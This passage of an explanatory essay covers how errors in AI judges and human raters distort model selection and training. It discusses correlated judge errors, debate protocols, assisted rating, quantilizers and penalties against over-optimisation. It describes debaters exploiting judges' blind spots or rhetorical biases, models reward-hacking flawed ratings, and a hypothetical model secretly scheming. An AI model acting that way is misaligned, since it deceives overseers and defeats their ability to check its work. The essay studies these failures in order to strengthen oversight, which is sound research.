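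One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models were more similar to each other. Harder questions explained little of this. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but its cause is unknown.

Newer models fit the pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20.

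Judges whose errors are more correlated can still share fewer mistakes. These figures imply that two of the stronger judges are both wrong on about 5% of pairs, and two of the weaker ones on about 16%. The effective number does not take each judge's accuracy into account. Adding three Gemini models and the five small models to the three strong judges raised it to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the stronger judges had a much smaller advantage. They were right 71% of the time with a correlation of 0.60, which implies that two of them are both wrong on about 21% of pairs, compared with 19% for two small models.

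Mistakes in the answer key could also account for some of the trend, since all the judges who rate a mislabeled pair correctly are marked wrong together. Suppose judges are truly wrong on 4% of pairs, independently of one another, and 4% of the labels are wrong. The judges would appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among weaker judges, but weaker judges make many more mistakes of their own, so wrong labels affect their correlation less.

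### When the judge resembles the author

Shared mistakes also distort scores when one model judges another's work. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key for scoring other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models.

Suppose a judge grades models against its own answers, which are right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60. It misses the same 20 questions as the judge and another 20, and it repeats the judge's wrong answer 12 times. The judge gives this model 72 points, which is 12 too many, and gives a perfect model 80, which is 20 too few, so the judge's error depends on the quality of the model. A copy of the judge would get 100 points, more than the perfect model.

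Goel and colleagues found similar favouritism when nine judges marked written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The scores a judge gave to different models correlated with how similar each model was to the judge, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

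Precise criteria do not remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check. When judging code, most judges still wrongly passed their own failed outputs more often than those of unrelated models. On a separate test of following instructions, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

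In best-of-n, a judge that resembles the author may overlook the mistakes the author makes, so candidates containing those mistakes score too high relative to the others. Favouring the author does no harm by itself, because the candidates usually all come from the same model and the bias raises all their scores equally.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows why disagreement between judges cannot warn developers of such mistakes. Each judge's error combines a shared error, common to all the judges, with an individual error. Averaging the ratings reduces the individual errors but not the shared one. Subtracting one judge's rating from another's removes the shared error, so disagreement measures only the errors that averaging would reduce anyway.

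If ten judges make uncorrelated errors, each with variance 4, the average variance of their ratings around the panel's mean is 3.6, and the error of that mean has variance 0.4. If the errors instead have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the judges agree far more, with an average variance of 0.36 around the mean, but the variance of the mean's error is 3.64, about nine times as large.

More elaborate statistics on the ratings cannot solve the problem. Suppose three judges give plan A 8, 9 and 10 points and plan B 4, 5 and 6. Plan A might be worth 9, or it might be worth −10 with every judge's error 19 points higher. The ratings would be the same in both cases. In general, adding an amount h to a response's true quality and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves the ratings unchanged. Telling the cases apart requires either outside evidence of quality or an assumption about how the errors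 arise. A shared error does not change which response wins if it is the same for every response to a prompt.

### How much can a search exploit the remaining error?

Afrin and Shihab also limit the damage when a developer picks the highest-rated of K candidates. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error, and assume that this error averages zero over the candidates and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance. The limits follow in two steps:

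1. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors, which averages at most √(2v·ln K). The panel therefore overrates the winner by no more than this on average.
2. The truly best candidate was rated no higher than the winner. The winner's shortfall in quality is therefore at most its own error minus the best candidate's error, which averages at most 2√(2v·ln K).

Neither step requires the error to be independent of quality, so the limits hold even when selection backfires. However, they are loose. For one judge with an error variance of 4 and K = 1,000, the limit on overrating is 7.4. The true figure is 5.8 if quality and error are normal and independent and quality has a variance of 1. With ten such judges and r = 0.5, the limit falls to 5.5.

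The best of 1,000 candidates is then worth 3.24 on average, so the limit on the shortfall guarantees a better choice than random only if v is below 0.19. Twenty-two judges with unrelated errors would bring v below that level, but no number of judges would if the correlation between their errors were 0.05 or more.

The limits also hold for a search that reacts to earlier ratings, as long as the errors still average zero and stay light-tailed at every step. Training against the panel can break that condition by moving the model towards answers that all the judges overrate.

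### Two outside measures of quality

Estimating v requires comparing the panel's ratings with an outside measure of quality, and one imperfect measure is not enough. The measure's own error becomes part of every judge's estimated error, so it can't be distinguished from an error the judges share.

Afrin and Shihab use two outside measures instead. They calculate the panel's error relative to each measure and take the covariance of the two results. If the measures' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, the two results share only the panel's true error, so their covariance estimates the variance of that error. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, estimates from one measure rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as that measure became noisier, while estimates from two stayed at 0.62.

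An exact verifier would be an ideal outside measure, but another language model may share the judges' mistakes. Even two reward models from different families were a poor pair of measures, with a rank correlation between their scores of 0.42 on school mathematics questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When the method used exact answers as one measure and 80 pairs of responses, its limits were too wide to be useful. Afrin and Shihab estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs.

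They also tested every panel that could be formed from five reward models on school mathematics, with 32 candidate answers to each of 120 questions. The plain average of all five models' ratings picked a correct answer for 10% of questions, compared with 37% for a perfect judge. This five-model panel beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.3 to 5.8) and overrated its chosen answers less. No other way of combining the ratings clearly did better, including taking the lowest rating or weighting judges by their error correlations. However, the model writing the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

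Other studies differ on how much weighting helps. Kohli found that the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between real and independent judges. Kuai and colleagues gained 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote by giving less weight to judges whose failures overlapped with those of other judges or the author.

### When averaging helps and when it backfires

Averaging can help even when errors grow with complexity, provided that each judge's errors are mostly private. The table shows the average quality of the highest-rated plan when several judges' ratings are averaged. It uses the earlier pool of 90 simple plans and 10 complex ones, with g = 2. The complex plans have an average quality of −5, and a plan picked at random from the whole pool has an average quality of −0.5.

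| Reviewers | Unrelated errors | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 10 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −2.9 |
| 100 | 6.0 | −0.5 | −2.8 |

Using a hundred reviewers turns a harmful choice into a good one if their errors are unrelated, but if the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the choice is no better than a random pick. Complex plans may also raise the correlation, if reviewers who cannot follow the details all rely on the same cues, such as a confident tone.

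Averaging more judges makes the choice worse when they all share an error that falls faster than quality rises. In the earlier example, where the reviewer marked careful plans down for listing their own risks, the average error on a plan of quality v was −1.5v. Suppose every reviewer makes this error, along with private errors. Averaging removes the private errors, so the panel's rating approaches v − 1.5v, or −0.5v, which ranks the plans from worst to best. The average quality of the highest-rated of 1,000 plans is −1.1 with one reviewer, −2.5 with ten and −3.1 with a hundred.

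These reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.56, so ten of them are equivalent to 1.6 independent reviewers. If the shared error were just as large but independent of quality, the effective number would be the same, but ten reviewers would raise the average quality of the chosen plan from 1.45 to 1.75. A developer therefore cannot use the effective number to predict whether adding judges will help or harm. Adding reviewers with the same habit only makes the panel reverse the order of the plans more reliably. A large panel would rank the plans correctly only if more than a third of its reviewers did not have the habit.

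## Do debate and AI assistance escape the problem?

Adding judges cannot correct a mistake that they all make. Decomposition and debate instead rely on the possibility that people who get a hard question wrong can still answer easier ones correctly. In decomposition, AI models split a hard question into smaller ones, and a fixed procedure combines the answers. In debate, two AI models argue, narrowing their dispute to a small question for a human judge.

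*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes only the step that calls a shared library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent answers that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

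Both methods need people to answer the small questions correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that current protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. The mathematical theory treats the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers any question, and defines the right answer to the main question in terms of the oracle's answers.

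Some versions of debate allow for noise. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a 2024 protocol in which the oracle's answers vary at random and are independent even when a question is repeated. Asking often enough then reveals the most common answer, but if a person misunderstands the question every time, that mistake is the correct answer under the theory.

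### When a debater can choose the question

Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of small questions, and each debate ends at a question that nobody chose with those mistakes in mind. The wrong side then wins about one debate in 100. If the developer holds five debates that end at unrelated questions and takes the majority verdict, the wrong side wins about one such set of five in 100,000.

Suppose an AI debater, Alice, is defending a false claim and can break it down in 1,000 ways. Each version contains one false sub-claim, and the judge would wrongly accept 1% of such sub-claims. On average, ten of the 1,000 versions will succeed, and the chance that at least one will is 99.996%. If training has taught Alice to choose one that succeeds, she wins every time. Her opponent, Bob, can challenge any sub-claim, but the judge will accept the false one and the others are true. Repeating the debate five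 times would produce the same wrong verdict each time.

The judge is wrong about 1% of small questions in both cases, but in the second case the mistakes that matter all favour false claims, because a debater with a true claim has no need to look for the judge's mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states that a guarantee's limit on the chance of passing a false claim must hold after every possible course of the dialogue, because a model's answers can steer which questions come next.

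Arguments are safer if they need several false sub-claims to reach a false conclusion. Suppose each of Alice's 1,000 versions needs three false sub-claims, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated. Bob can challenge any of the three, so a version succeeds only if the judge would accept them all, which happens about once in a million. Alice then has about a 0.1% chance of having a winning version. But if the judge would accept all three for the same reason, such as a mistaken belief about how the software works, the extra false sub-claims add no protection.

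### Giving the opponent a budget of corrections

A 2025 proposal for handling systematic human errors is meant to build this kind of protection into the rules of debate, even if no one knows where the errors are. In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false.

1. The developer starts with a checking procedure that would be too long to run in full. It may put questions to people, but it cannot inspect how they reach their answers.
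2. The developer assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ.
3. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions, covering at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the procedure asks a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with any other.
4. Alice wins only if the argument still succeeds after Bob's changes.

If the assumption in step 2 is true, Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct them, so a false statement cannot win because of human error. A true statement can win only if its argument would survive any set of errors of that size. This holds if both debaters have unlimited computing power.

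Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so the proposal uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, to decide whether to mark each question. The developer resets Cliff before every question to keep the rule consistent, and samples questions from μ to check that Cliff does not mark too many. Cliff would have to work out in advance which questions matter, and this could be very hard.

The choice of μ is a more basic difficulty. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could ask strange questions that mostly fall within that 1%. The developer could instead define μ as the questions that trained debaters actually ask, which are easy to observe, but then the assumption that people answer 99% of them correctly is much less plausible.

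A reader raised the opposite problem for a broad μ, using the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops. The questions relevant to that program are such a small fraction of all questions that Bob could change the answers to all of them. If μ covers a million questions and ε is 1%, Bob may change 10,000 answers. An argument about a single safety plan might depend on only 500, so no true statement about the plan could win. Broadening μ therefore makes the assumption more plausible but can make the debate useless, and narrowing it has the opposite effect.

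The same reader asked how to measure ε for questions without an answer key. One suggestion was to have larger and more expert teams recheck some answers. Another was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly. This finds the largest ε at which debates are still useful, but does not show that it is large enough. The proposal also includes no proof that any of this works for debaters with limited computing power.

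### When neither debater can find the flaw

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge, because the debaters have limited computing power. Suppose Alice says that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong about at least one range. But to find out which, he would have to factor the number, which neither debater can do in a reasonable time. Bob has to guess, and will usually challenge a true claim and lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has arisen spontaneously in experiments.

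In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' alternative, prover-estimator debate, Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then chooses one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains only if the next round, or the human judge at the end, shows an error in that direction.

Suppose one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep Alice's average gains from false answers low without using vastly more computing power than Alice.

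An honest Alice can win if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims barely affect the conclusion. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability because an earlier version's main theorem contained an error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee so that it holds for each question, not just on average over many. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must fail, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a failure by checking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 do, a single failure would reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the paper's rules, Bob wins immediately if he shows that an argument is this sensitive.

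A long mathematical proof also fails this test, because one wrong step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could check mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate only for the rest.

The debate can continue inside the study that Bob picks. If there are three levels and Bob has a one in four chance at each, he reaches a false small claim in one debate out of 64. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch a dishonest Alice about 99% of the time, whereas checking everything would mean judging almost a million small claims.

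These figures are for a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims at random, an honest Alice also has a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 300 debates, so the developer would have to count losses instead. If the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, an honest Alice loses about 20 of 2,000 debates and a dishonest one loses about 51, a difference that is easy to detect.

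Counting does not help if the debaters know the judge's weak points. If Alice is dishonest and relies only on false studies that the judge believes, she would also lose about 20 debates in 2,000. If Bob ignores the rules for picking at random, he could lead an honest Alice to a true study that the judge disbelieves, and win every time.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that spot checks can sometimes replace the opponent. If a conclusion would survive errors in 5% of the human answers behind it, an AI defending a false conclusion must misreport more than 5% of them. Sixty random checks would find a misreported answer about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, but shared errors would remain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise list systematic human error among the problems their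 protocol leaves open.

### Can debaters sway human judges?

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI-written debates about detective stories and judge who the culprit was. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

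If training taught debaters to use such tricks mainly when the evidence is against them, the error would depend on who is right, as with the invented quotations in the earlier example.

The experiment may overstate the effect in a real debate. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. But training could produce tricks that work better than these four.

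People can also recover from a mistaken start. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), about half of the judges began with a wrong belief about the subject. The main result was that debate led humans, but not weaker AI models, to correct their judgments.

### Answer if you know, defer if you do not

AI can also assist a single rater without debating an opponent. In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

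Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This would fit the results on factual questions, where people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. However, harder questions could also cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern does not prove the explanation. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where they could rarely have known the answer themselves.

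This strategy stops working once the model is right about everything the person knows. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and a model is right on 70% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they are right on 82%, because the person corrects the model's mistakes on the questions the person knows. A better model might be right on all of those questions and on 90% of the rest. It would then be right on 94% of questions with or without the person, who would have nothing to correct and would accept all its remaining mistakes.

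Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people discussed hard two-choice questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people talking to it only 69%. A second group also saw the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which did not differ significantly from the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions from the same model.

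| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and its research suggestions | 73% |

The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, and anyone who had accepted every answer would have done about as well. People's confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after their research, even when the answers were wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help them a little. But when they found no contradicting evidence, many took that as a sign that the model was right. The suggestions also often led them in unhelpful directions. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

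A rater who always defers gives every answer full marks, so the rating error is zero on right answers and as large as possible on wrong ones. The error therefore depends entirely on quality. These experiments used simple forms of help, old models and non-experts, so they do not show that full debates would fail. Earlier studies found that debate helps judges more than a single AI adviser does, but the advisers in those studies argued for the wrong answer half the time, which makes deferring a poor strategy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges beat a leading model that was free to give its own answer.

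### Dividing the work between people and AI

In 2025, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues proposed two ways to combine human and AI raters. One is rater assistance, in which an AI points out flaws to a human rater, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. The other is hybridisation, in which people and AI rate separately and the developer uses whichever rating is likely to be better for each item, based for example on the AI's confidence. The person never sees the AI's rating, so it cannot bias theirs.

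Suppose an AI rater is confident about 70% of items and right on 95% of those, but right on only half of the rest. A person is right on 80% of each group. Using the AI's rating where it is confident and the person's elsewhere gives 90.5% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the AI alone and 80% for the person alone.

Training on the combined ratings would still favour items that the AI rates confidently but wrongly, because no person checks them. Having people check a random sample of the confidently rated items could reveal these errors, if people can recognise them.

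Bridgers and colleagues also called people "definitionally accurate" about human values. A reader objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements. The researchers replied that they meant people are the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to draw out. In a debate, a judge's carefully considered answer may define the truth about what people want, but it does not determine facts such as whether monitoring software loses alerts.

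### Combining evidence that fails together

Even if people judge every small question correctly, someone still has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this step is a weak point in plans to have AI agents do alignment research. Such research ends in an overall assessment of whether the next model is safe, and that assessment may draw on many papers that share the same hidden assumption.

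They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, that is, not secretly pursuing its own goals. To add numbers, suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper had a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is not scheming and a 30% chance if it is. If the ten results are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 59,000.

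Now suppose all ten papers rely on one theory of how AI models behave, which has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the theory is wrong, reassuring results are equally likely whether the model is scheming or not. The ten papers together then leave the chance of scheming at about one in 21, and a hundred more based on the same theory would not lower it. Every paper may have reported its results correctly, so a debate about any one of them might find nothing wrong.

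Bowkis and colleagues expect such connections to be more common in AI-written research, because the agents share training data and often the same weights. Human reviewers also share biases. Papers, like judges, can be connected as a group even when no two are correlated. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

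Most oversight protocols combine sub-claims by a simple rule, such as requiring all of them to be true. Prover-estimator debate lets Bob express how sub-claims depend on one another, but only by giving a probability to every combination of answers. There are 1,024 combinations for ten papers and about 10^30 for a hundred. The debaters still need a correct rule for drawing a conclusion about the model from the papers.

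As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents condense a body of research into a few new papers. The developer would score these by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People could read the new papers more carefully, but a mistaken theory behind all the original papers could carry over into the new ones without lowering their score.

Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful about part of this work in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argued that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has generally progressed, but credit repeated testing more than good individual judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an 1887 experiment and Einstein's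 1905 theory led them to give it up. A developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe might not get the chance to correct the mistake. Carlsmith's optimism is therefore easier to accept for experiments that others can safely repeat than for the final judgement about what the results imply for a more capable model.

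## How far should one optimise against a rating in each case?

A developer who has to act on a rating can't wait for an error-free rater. How strongly they should select on the rating depends on how the rater's errors behave, which they can often learn from an audit.

| How the error behaves | What an audit would find | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed and nearly independent of quality | Quality keeps rising with the rating | Select as hard as the budget allows |
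| Independent of quality but heavy-tailed | Quality falls back among the highest ratings | Cap the ratings or use fewer candidates |
| Wider on complex plans | Errors grow faster than effects | Shrink ratings by class, then compare |
| Near zero on verified work, large elsewhere | Large errors only in unverified work | Rank verified work apart |
| Falls faster than quality rises | Better plans get lower ratings | Stop selecting on the rating |
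| Unknown | Too few reliable results to tell | Limit the selection pressure |

In the first case, errors can depend on quality to a fair degree. In the normal model, harder selection keeps helping as long as errors fall more slowly than quality rises, though the gains slow down. With independent errors of variance 4 and quality of variance 1, the best-rated of 1,000 plans has an average quality of 1.45, and the best-rated of a million has an average quality of 2.17.

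### Shrinking ratings by class

When a rater's errors vary more on complex plans, the same rating can indicate different quality for different kinds of plan. Using figures for each plan's class to convert its rating into an estimate of quality corrects for this. Suppose an audit of past plans found the following.

| | Short plans | Long plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 2 | 0 |
| Variance of quality | 4 | 25 |
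| Average error | 0 | 5 |
| Variance of error | 1 | 100 |

A reviewer now rates a short plan 7 and a long plan 15.

1. Subtract the average error for the class, which leaves 7 and 10.
2. Subtract the average quality for the class, which leaves 5 and 10.
3. Multiply by quality's share of the rating's variance, which is 4/5 for short plans and 25/125 for long ones. This leaves 4 and 2.
4. Add back the average quality. The estimates are 6 for the short plan and 2 for the long one.

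The ranking has reversed, and the long plan would need a rating of 35 to draw level.

Shrinking also improves the choice from the earlier pool of 90 simple and 10 complex plans at g = 2. When the complex plans average −5, the highest-rated plan is worth −3.5 on average, while the plan with the highest estimate after shrinking is worth 1.7. When they average 0, shrinking raises the average value of the chosen plan from 1.5 to 1.9 and still selects a complex plan 36% of the time.

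A fixed multiplier is correct only if quality and error are normally distributed and independent within each class. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the largest ratings should get a much smaller multiplier than the moderate ones. A plan's class must also be hard to fake, or authors will present long plans as several short ones.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adjusts each answer's rating instead. It subtracts a penalty that is small for answers typical of the model and large for unusual ones, then runs best-of-n on the adjusted ratings. However, such a penalty has to grow with the number of candidates. If the errors are normal, the largest of 10 averages 1.5 standard deviations and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.2, so a penalty of two standard deviations is enough for 10 candidates but not for 1,000. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic,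 and found that training against it needed no KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation.

Ratings of verified work have almost no error, so they don't need shrinking. Shrinking the ratings of unverified work requires knowing how widely their errors vary, and no fixed multiplier would have been small enough for the rater who was off by v² on bad plans. Ranking verified and unverified work separately avoids having to compare their ratings.

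### Capping the ratings

If nobody knows how the errors behave, limiting the selection pressure reduces the risk they pose and gives up fairly little. In the normal example above, a developer who stops at 1,000 candidates keeps two-thirds of the gain available from a million.

One way to limit optimisation pressure is to cap the rating of each output. Without a cap, under the earlier 1/x² power law, a model could raise its average rating by 20 points at almost no KL divergence by producing ever rarer outputs with ever larger errors. If all ratings lie between 0 and 100, Pinsker's inequality shows that the same gain requires a KL divergence of at least 0.08. The cap has to apply to each output because, if only the average were capped, one enormous rating could still lift it to the limit.

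A cap also weakens best-of-n. If 1% of outputs reach the cap, then among several thousand candidates many will tie for first place. The choice between them is random, so adding more candidates neither helps nor harms.

How much value a cap loses depends on the distribution of quality. Suppose the rater is perfect and the cap falls at the top 1% of 10,000 plans. If quality is normal, the capped choice averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the uncapped choice averages 3.9. If the chance that quality exceeds v is 1/v², the capped choice is worth 20 on average and the uncapped one 177. A cap therefore loses most of the available value when a few plans are worth far more than the rest.

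A lower limit on the scale for outcomes can be dangerous. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 10% chance of doing 1,000 points of harm, so it is worth −91 on average. If the scale stops at −10, the plan scores 8 and beats a safe plan worth 5. Capping only the top of the scale is safer.

### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, proposed a different limit called a quantilizer. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the developer picks a trusted source of actions, such as the plans that people would write, ranks its output by rating, and draws at random from the top fraction q.

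A quantilizer can make no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If the source produces a disastrous plan once in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses one at most once in 10,000, even if the rater gives every disastrous plan the top rating. By comparison, the model that produced million-point errors once in 100,000 outputs had made them ten million times as likely as they were under its base model, which produced them once in a trillion.

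Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, but the quantilizer gets a higher average rating for the same risk. With normally distributed ratings, a random draw from the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 averages 2.51. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on harm does better than the quantilizer.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the guarantee to raters who sometimes underrate. Let k be the average error over the trusted source, and suppose the rater never underrates a plan by more than c points. Then

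average quality ≥ average rating − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

Suppose k = 0.1, q = 0.05, and the top 5% of plans have an average rating of 8. If the rater never underrates, the average quality of those plans is at least 6. If the rater can underrate by 1 point, that lower bound drops to −13. This is because many small underestimates can cancel out rare, huge overestimates in the average error. For example, a rater who underrates 999 plans in 1,000 by 1 point and overrates the other by 999 has an average error of zero, but the overrated plans make up 2% of the top 5%, and ratings in that group exceed quality by 19 points on average.

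If underestimates have no limit, the only method with any guarantee is a random draw from the trusted source. If instead the rater never overrates by more than a known amount, Carey shows that a quantilizer's guarantee is worse than that of either the top-rated plan or a random draw.

Tests of quantilizers have mostly used games. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent moved around a grid where good tiles paid 0.9 and one faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary learning agent stayed on the faulty tile. Quantilizing agents observed similar rewards but earned much more true reward, though with more variation. Carey used three harder games with flawed scores and up to 3,835 recorded human attempts. Agents trained to maximise the flawed score exploited it in all three, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But the quantilizers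 clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings in only one game, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that nobody knows where trusted distributions should come from or how to set q. Lowering q may seem to improve results while increasing the risk, until the method fails, possibly without warning. Repetition also weakens the guarantee when harm comes from how steps combine. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps at q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become 10^10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad results.

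### When a correlation breaks under optimisation

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single output can become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead limit an average over all outputs. Their guarantee uses the correlation r between rating and quality under the starting model, which a developer can measure. They say reward hacking occurs when that correlation is positive but optimising the rating leaves true quality below the starting model's.

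Their limit uses the chi-squared divergence, χ². If the starting model produces an output with probability Q and the trained model with probability P, then χ² is the trained model's average of P/Q, minus 1. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the starting model, the theorem is

quality gain ≥ (rating gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

The idea of the proof is as follows.

1. Rescale rating and quality so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting model. The rating then equals r times quality, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality.
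2. Training can raise the average of this remainder by at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. Subtract the most that the remainder could have contributed from the rating gain, and divide by r.

The proof requires finite variances but not independence, so the error may depend on quality in any way that leaves the overall correlation at r. The next table applies the theorem to a random draw from the top-rated outputs, assuming the ratings are normally distributed.

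| Share drawn from | χ² | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.8 | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Top 10% | 9 | −0.06 | 0.86 |
| Top 1% | 99 | −4.13 | −0.46 |

If quality and rating were jointly normal, the actual gains at r = 0.8 would be 0.6, 1.4 and 2.1. The guarantee is much lower because it has to hold under the worst dependence consistent with the correlation. A developer who wants a guarantee of improvement can therefore select only mildly, even with a good rater.

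The χ² penalty works where the KL penalty fails because χ² depends on the ratio P/Q itself, while KL depends on the ratio's logarithm. In the earlier power-law example, moving to rarer outputs with larger errors cut the KL divergence from 0.08 to 0.00015 but left χ² at about 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations the trained and starting models reach, as well as their choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a model that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting model's choices, yet its patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

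They tested the penalties in five settings. The table gives median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

| Setting | Starting model | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on situations and choices | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
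| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
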